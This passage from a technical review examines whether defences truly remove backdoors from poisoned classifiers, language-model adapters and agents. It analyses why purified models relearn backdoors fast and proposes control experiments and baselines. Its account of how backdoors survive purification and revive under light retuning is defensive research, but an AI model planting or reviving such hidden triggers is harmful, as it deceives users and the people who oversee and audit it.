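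The two accounts also make different predictions about what a purified model will find easy to learn. Distance explains why the old backdoor returns quickly, but it gives no reason to expect a head start on a backdoor that the model never had. A surviving part could help with any backdoor that uses it. Some experiments that would distinguish the accounts are:

| Experiment | Prediction from distance | Prediction from surviving parts |
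|---|---|---|
| Purify two copies to the same distance from the backdoored weights, one by deleting the output part and one by weakening everything | Similar speed | The copy with an intact detector relearns faster |
| Retune with the old trigger and a new payload | Little or no head start | A head start if the detector survived |
| Retune with a new trigger and the old payload | Little or no head start | A head start if the output part survived |
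| Set $B$ to zero, keep the poisoned $A$ and continue training the same adapter | As slow as a new adapter | Faster than a new adapter |

None of the four papers reports these tests. The two tests with mixed triggers and payloads would be the most useful, because they could also show which part survived. When a test uses a new payload, the clean baseline has to learn the same payload, since some payloads are easier to learn than others.

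A tester could record which weights change during retuning and whether they move back towards the backdoored model. Suppose a defence deleted only the output part of the backdoor, and retuning rebuilt it in the last layers, in a different direction from the original. The surviving detector would explain the speed of relearning, and the model would have regained its backdoor without returning to its old weights. If the weights instead moved straight back, the result would fit both explanations, because the shortest way to repair a missing part may be to put it back where it was.

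## What else could make relearning fast, and what slow relearning fails to prove

A purified model might relearn a backdoor quickly because its weights are still close to the backdoored ones or because parts of the backdoor survive. Both explanations assume that purification left something behind. A relearning gap is evidence of this, but a purified model can also learn quickly for other reasons, and a model that learns slowly may still contain a backdoor.

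### The argument from a fast return

Min and colleagues reason that a clean model can't learn a backdoor from a few poisoned images, so a purified model that regains it within a few epochs must still hold some of the features it learned from the attack. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The purified model and the clean model get the same dose.
2. The clean model barely learns the backdoor from it.
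3. The purified model learns the backdoor almost at once, so its weights give it a head start.
4. Only the original poisoning could have supplied that head start.

If all four premises hold, part of the backdoor survived. The tester controls the first and measures the second and third. The fourth is harder to establish because the defence has changed the weights too.

The best support for it is exact purification, after which models with the same history of poisoning relearned slowly.

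The query-based attack may not show that purified models still treat triggered and ordinary images differently. Its faint patterns revived the backdoor on images that carried the trigger and left predictions on ordinary images unchanged, but the network that draws the patterns may have learned to recognise the trigger itself. That network sees the whole image, and Min and colleagues trained it on 500 ordinary and 500 triggered images to change the model's answers only on the triggered ones.

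### The model may know the payload but not the trigger

A poisoned model learns when to misbehave and what to output, and a defence might remove only the first. The purified model would then no longer react to the trigger but could still easily produce the attacker's command. Five examples might be enough to attach the command to the old trigger, or to any other phrase, and the attack success rate would rebound as fast as if the whole backdoor had survived.

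A result from Fu and Gao makes this plausible. When they projected the trigger direction out of only the early or middle layers of their smallest model, the share of ordinary prompts, without the trigger, that produced the malicious command rose from 8.3% to 66.7%. They think the edit disturbed normal instruction following, so the model fell back on a memorised payload.

In the image experiments, the payload is a label that a clean CIFAR-10 classifier already gives to a tenth of all images, so knowing the payload can't explain the fast relearning. A general bias towards that label can't explain it either, because it would have lowered accuracy on ordinary images, and that accuracy hardly changed.

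The reply is weaker for language models. The head start disappeared when Fu and Gao shuffled the columns of the poisoned $B$, so the adapter's output directions alone don't produce it. But the shuffle may also have scrambled whatever encodes the command.

A tester could check for payload memory before any retuning, by comparing the probability of the payload with and without the trigger:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log\pi(a^*\mid x\oplus\delta)-\log\pi(a^*\mid x)\big].$$

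If the payload is more likely under the purified model than under a clean model, but equally so with and without the trigger, the purified model has retained the payload but doesn't respond to the trigger. If its $\Delta$ is clearly larger than the clean model's, it still responds to the trigger. The check takes a few forward passes, but Fu and Gao report the payload's loss only for triggered examples during retuning.

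Whether payload memory counts as a surviving backdoor depends partly on the definition. A clean model should not favour the attacker's web address, so a model that does still contains something that the poisoning put there. Under a strict definition, the defence has not removed the backdoor. But the old trigger no longer activates the behaviour, and an attacker who poisons the model again gains as much from a new trigger as from the old one.

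### The defence may make any retraining easier

Sha and colleagues thought fast re-injection was a side effect of the defence. If so, purification may leave the weights in a state that lets the model learn many things quickly, including a backdoor it was never trained on.

Sha and colleagues did find that defences change models in ways unrelated to backdoors. In a membership inference attack, an attacker guesses whether a given image was in the model's training data. On a CIFAR-10 model with the BadNets backdoor, super-fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of these guesses from 61.8% to 56.9%. On a model with the Blended backdoor, ABL raised it from 76.5% to 81.5%. A defence that changes how closely a model fits its old data could also change how fast it fits new data, though the researchers did not test this.

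Exact purification answers this only in part, because it says little about pruning or projection, or about other triggers.

The missing control is a sham purification, which applies the same defence to a model that never had a backdoor and then retunes it. If this model also learns quickly, the defence itself caused the speed. Fu and Gao did the first step when they projected the strongest direction out of a harmless adapter, which removed 23% of the norm of $B$. They measured the effect on the model's answers but did not retune the model.

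For projection, the result is fairly easy to guess. Deleting part of a harmless adapter moves the model towards the base model. Neither the harmless adapter nor the base model learned the backdoor in the first epoch, so a model between them probably wouldn't either. General ease of retraining therefore probably doesn't explain the first-epoch gap in that study. The guess is much less reliable for defences that train the model for many steps, such as super-fine-tuning.

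Sham controls are practical even for larger models. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter agent on only benign examples to separate fine-tuning's effect on its usefulness from the backdoor's. A retuning study could use the same control when measuring relearning speed.

### The baseline may be a poor match

The clean baseline stands in for the purified model as it would have been without the poisoning. In Fu and Gao's work, the purified adapter's first-epoch loss was 5.7 times lower than the base model's and 7.6 times lower than the benign adapter's. The larger figure partly reflects how strongly the benign adapter resisted the payload.

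Their explanation of this resistance uses a first-order approximation. Let $W_{\text{base}}$ be the base weights, $\Delta W$ the benign adapter's change to them, and $G$ the gradient of the poison loss at $W_{\text{base}}$. Then

$$L(W_{\text{base}}+\Delta W)\approx L(W_{\text{base}})+\langle G,\Delta W\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The last term is positive when benign training happens to have moved the weights in a direction that makes the payload less likely. If a random rotation $Q$ scrambles the adapter's output directions, the term becomes $\langle G,Q\Delta W\rangle$. Because $Q$ and $-Q$ are equally likely, it averages to zero, and its variance is

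$$\frac{1}{d}\,\|G\,\Delta W^\top\|_F^2,$$

which shrinks as the output dimension $d$ grows. This fits the finding that the rotated adapter learned the backdoor about as fast as the base model. The approximation holds only for small changes in the weights, so it explains why the loss rose better than it explains by how much.

That term can be positive or negative, depending on what the benign data contain. A different set of harmless instructions, perhaps one full of download commands, could push the weights towards the payload and make the baseline learn unusually fast. A poorly matched baseline can therefore hide a gap in learning speed or create one.

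The choice of baseline can also reverse the conclusion about a defence. Fu and Gao used projection to remove six directions from an adapter. Judged by ASR, the resulting adapter relearned no faster than the base model but much faster than the benign adapter. The base model is probably the fairer comparison, because the projection had removed most of the effect of benign training. A better baseline would be an adapter trained on the same 1,000 harmless instructions without the 50 poisoned ones, then projected in the same way.

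The clean classifiers of Min and colleagues are not perfect matches for the purified models either, because the purified models went through a defence after their original training, often 20 more epochs, and the clean models apparently did not. For most attacks the gap between the two is far too large for this to matter, but it could matter for the weaker results, such as the 12.23% against 4.44% for one attack on DenseNet-161.

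### The dose may sit near the threshold

Near the dose at which any model learns the backdoor, ASR rises steeply, and a small head start can look like a large one. As an invented example, suppose ASR after $t$ steps is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-T)/3}},$$

where $T$ is the step at which it reaches 50%. If $T$ is 50 for the clean model and 44 for the purified one, the purified model saves only 12% of the steps. But at step 47 its ASR is 73%, against 27% for the clean model. Ordinary differences between training runs might produce a head start of six steps without any leftover backdoor.

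Fu and Gao's repeated test may be near such a threshold, because the purified model's loss there was only 27% lower than the clean model's.

Thresholds also differ between backdoors. Huang and colleagues trained an agent to create a calendar event when the user wrote in French, and it learned this backdoor fully at every learning rate they report between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. Another backdoor, which sent out a private file when the user connected from certain internet addresses, needed a rate of at least 10⁻⁴. Two more had an ASR of zero at 3 × 10⁻⁶. A dose well below the threshold for one trigger and payload may be near the threshold for another.

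If a purified model relearns the backdoor much faster than a control model at several doses of poisoned data, the choice of dose doesn't explain the gap. But a gap that appears or disappears with a different seed or a slight change in learning rate is poor evidence of anything.

### Separating the explanations with old and new triggers

The tests with mixed triggers and payloads can show whether the detector or the output part survived, and they are more useful as a complete set of four. The tester retunes copies of the purified model on each combination of old or new trigger and old or new payload, and compares each copy with a clean model retuned on the same examples. In the table, "gap" means that the purified model learns faster than the clean one.

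| Explanation | Old trigger, old payload | Old trigger, new payload | New trigger, old payload | New trigger, new payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The specific link from trigger to payload survived | Gap | No gap | No gap | No gap |
| The detector survived | Gap | Gap | No gap | No gap |
| Only memory of the payload survived | Gap | No gap | Gap | No gap |
| The defence made all retraining easier | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
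| The baseline resists the old payload | Gap | No gap | Gap | No gap |
| The dose is near the threshold | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable | Unstable |

Every explanation in the table allows a gap in the first column, which is the only combination used in the usual retuning attack. The other columns separate most of the explanations, but payload memory and a baseline that resists the payload give the same pattern. To tell those two apart, the tester needs a second baseline with different benign training.

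Several explanations can be true at once, and the design can estimate how much each contributes. Let $R$ be the number of steps the clean model needs divided by the number the purified model needs. In an invented case, $R$ is 12 for the old trigger and payload, 2 for the old trigger with a new payload, 3 for a new trigger with the old payload, and 1 when both are new. The defence has not made retraining easier in general. The surviving detector accounts for a factor of 2 and payload memory for a factor of 3. Together they would give 6, and the rest belongs to the link between them:

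$$\frac{R_{\text{old,old}}\,R_{\text{new,new}}}{R_{\text{old,new}}\,R_{\text{new,old}}}=\frac{12\times 1}{2\times 3}=2.$$

Subtracting step counts instead of dividing them could give a different answer about the link, so testers have to choose a method before seeing the results.

The tester should confirm that the new trigger doesn't already set off the backdoor in the unpurified model. Fu and Gao's backdoor succeeded 60.4% of the time on 20 suffixes that included "hello" and "123", which look nothing like the code comment in the poisoned data. Either might have been a bad choice of new trigger for that model.

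It is also safer to pick a trigger of a different kind. When Huang and colleagues installed a second backdoor with the same type of trigger as the first, such as another city or another language, the original action never persisted. Triggers of the same type seem to interfere with each other. In models with up to four backdoors, teaching the agent to behave well on one trigger also brought 52 of 60 other backdoors below a 5% attack success rate.

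The new payload should be about as long and as hard to learn as the old one. The tester has to set the dose separately for each combination. With one purified model, two baselines and three seeds, the design takes 36 runs. At Fu and Gao's dose, each run makes four passes over five examples.

No published study appears to have run all four combinations with a clean baseline, although several groups had the materials:

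- Sha and colleagues had five attacks on the same dataset but re-injected into each model only the backdoor that it had before.
- Min and colleagues had four triggers with one target label. Retuning a model purified of the BadNet backdoor on Blended images would have tested a new trigger with the old payload.
- Fu and Gao trained one adapter with three triggers and three payloads and another with five of each, but report no retuning with a new trigger or a new payload.

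Huang and colleagues have the most suitable setup, with nine triggers and seven harmful actions that can be combined into 63 backdoors. But their defender always installs a second backdoor with a different trigger and a different action from the attacker's. They install it while the original still works and record what happens to the original. They don't compare how fast the backdoored model and a clean model learn the second backdoor.

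### Why slow relearning does not show removal

Removal is a claim about every dose. Let $T_\tau(M;d)$ be the number of steps model $M$ needs to reach the threshold $\tau$ at dose $d$. If nothing usable survives, then

$$T_\tau(\text{purified};d)\gtrsim T_\tau(\text{clean};d)\quad\text{for every } d.$$

One reliable gap at one dose is enough to refute this claim, once the tester has ruled out the other explanations, but finding no gap at a dose confirms the claim only for that dose.

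In experiments by Sha and colleagues, a super-fine-tuned model looked robust after three epochs with poison in 0.1% of the training images, but with ten times as much poison the defended models learned the backdoor far faster than the clean one did. A tester who tried only the smaller dose could have concluded that super-fine-tuning had removed the backdoor.

The learning rate matters too. Min and colleagues planted their CIFAR-10 backdoors at a starting rate of 0.1, ten times the rate they used for retuning. The low ASR of the models defended by PAM, or by exact purification, was measured after this light retuning. Stronger retuning might or might not restore the backdoor faster than a clean model learns it.

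Raising the dose has a limit, because aggressive training can break the model. In six of Huang and colleagues' LoRA runs, a high learning rate gave an ASR of 100%, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell to between 0% and 8%. The original model's success rate was 50% to 69%, depending on the kind of task. If a purified model produces the payload only after damage like that, the result shows little about what the defence left behind.

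The outcome can also depend on the mix of retuning data. In the unlearning experiments, unrelated text sometimes restored what a model had lost and sometimes did not. A defence that resists poisoned examples might therefore fail against other data. Huang and colleagues describe an attack by Cui and others that aligns the poisoned training signal with that of ordinary tasks, so that the backdoor persists through later fine-tuning. Ordinary training might even help restore such a backdoor after a defence has weakened it, but this is a conjecture.

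Resistance doesn't carry over between triggers either. Fu and Gao applied their strongest defence, which removes six directions and fills the space with benign ones, to backdoors with different triggers. No model produced the payload after the first epoch of retuning, but the second epoch separated them:

| Trigger | ASR after epoch 2 | Loss in epoch 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code comment at the end | 25.0% | 2.646 |
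| Natural business phrases | 50.0% | 3.132 |
| Clause at the beginning or middle | 50.0% | 2.602 |
| Double negation | 100% | 2.278 |
| Two clauses together, 30 harmless examples per clause | 100% | 2.521 |
| Two clauses together, 90 harmless examples per clause | 100% | 2.463 |

For half of the backdoors tested, the defence gave no visible protection after the second epoch. Testing only the code-comment trigger would have made it seem to slow relearning in general. Without clean baselines for the other triggers, it isn't clear whether the difference came from leftover parts of the backdoor or from some triggers being easier to learn.

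### Defences that slow relearning without removing the backdoor

A model can be slow to learn a backdoor for reasons other than removal. Fu and Gao's benign adapter never had a backdoor, yet it learned the payload more slowly than the base model. A defender can add the same resistance to a model that still contains remnants of a backdoor.

The defence with benign directions seems to slow relearning without removing what remains of the backdoor. After the six-direction projection, about 16.5% of the trigger's effect on the adapter's output remained, by the paper's measure. The first-epoch loss was 1.981, below the base model's 2.270, so the projected model may have kept a small head start. Adding the benign directions raised the loss to 2.646, above the base model's, but the method adds them alongside the remnant, which stays in the adapter. In a comparison with the base model, the added resistance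 would hide any head start from the remnant.

The right baseline for this defence is an adapter with the same benign directions as the defended model but no remnant. The nearest available model is the full benign adapter, which had a loss of 3.020, compared with 2.646 for the defended model. The difference could come from the remnant or from the two benign directions that the defence left out. Retuning the benign directions alone would distinguish between these explanations.

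The defence still has some use, since a model that needs more poisoned examples is harder to poison, whatever the reason. But the protection depends on the added directions, and later training that changes them could expose what remains of the backdoor.

A similar worry applies to PAM, which protects the model mainly against movement straight back towards the backdoored weights. An attack that reaches a working backdoor by another route, using a different optimiser or a modified trigger, might do better. Min and colleagues retuned PAM models only with the original triggers.

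Scaling down a backdoored adapter gives a model that certainly still contains its backdoor. Fu and Gao multiplied every entry of $B$ in the Spark-X2.6-4B adapter by the same number. The training trigger succeeded 91.7% of the time at a factor of 0.7, 25.0% at 0.5 and never at 0.3. At 0.3 every direction of the backdoor is still present at reduced strength, and dividing $B$ by 0.3 restores the original adapter exactly. Fu and Gao did not retune the model scaled by 0.3. Doing so would be a useful check on the test, because a retuning attack that found no gap here would be too weak to detect a backdoor known to be present.

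The reverse check is harder because a purified adapter is certain to be free of the backdoor only if $B$ is set to zero, which also removes everything useful the adapter learned.

### What each result licenses

If a purified model relearns a backdoor from a dose of poisoned data that barely affects a well-matched clean model, we can conclude that the purified weights make that trigger and payload easier to learn. That is reason enough not to describe the backdoor as removed, and to keep outside data out of the model's later training. To show that the model still detects the trigger, the tester also needs to find that it learns a new payload faster than the clean model when the payload is paired with the old trigger, but not when it is paired with a new one. Without these controls, the faster relearning might come from memory of the payload or from the model being easier to retrain in general.

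If the purified model learns the backdoor no faster than the baseline, that result applies only to the trigger, learning rates, data mixes and numbers of poisoned examples tested. The result is stronger evidence if the same test detects a backdoor that the tester has merely scaled down, but it still doesn't certify removal. Fu and Gao recommend repeating the retuning test periodically, screening adapters before use and filtering the model's output. The retuning test requires the real trigger, so if nobody has found it, only the screening and filtering are available.
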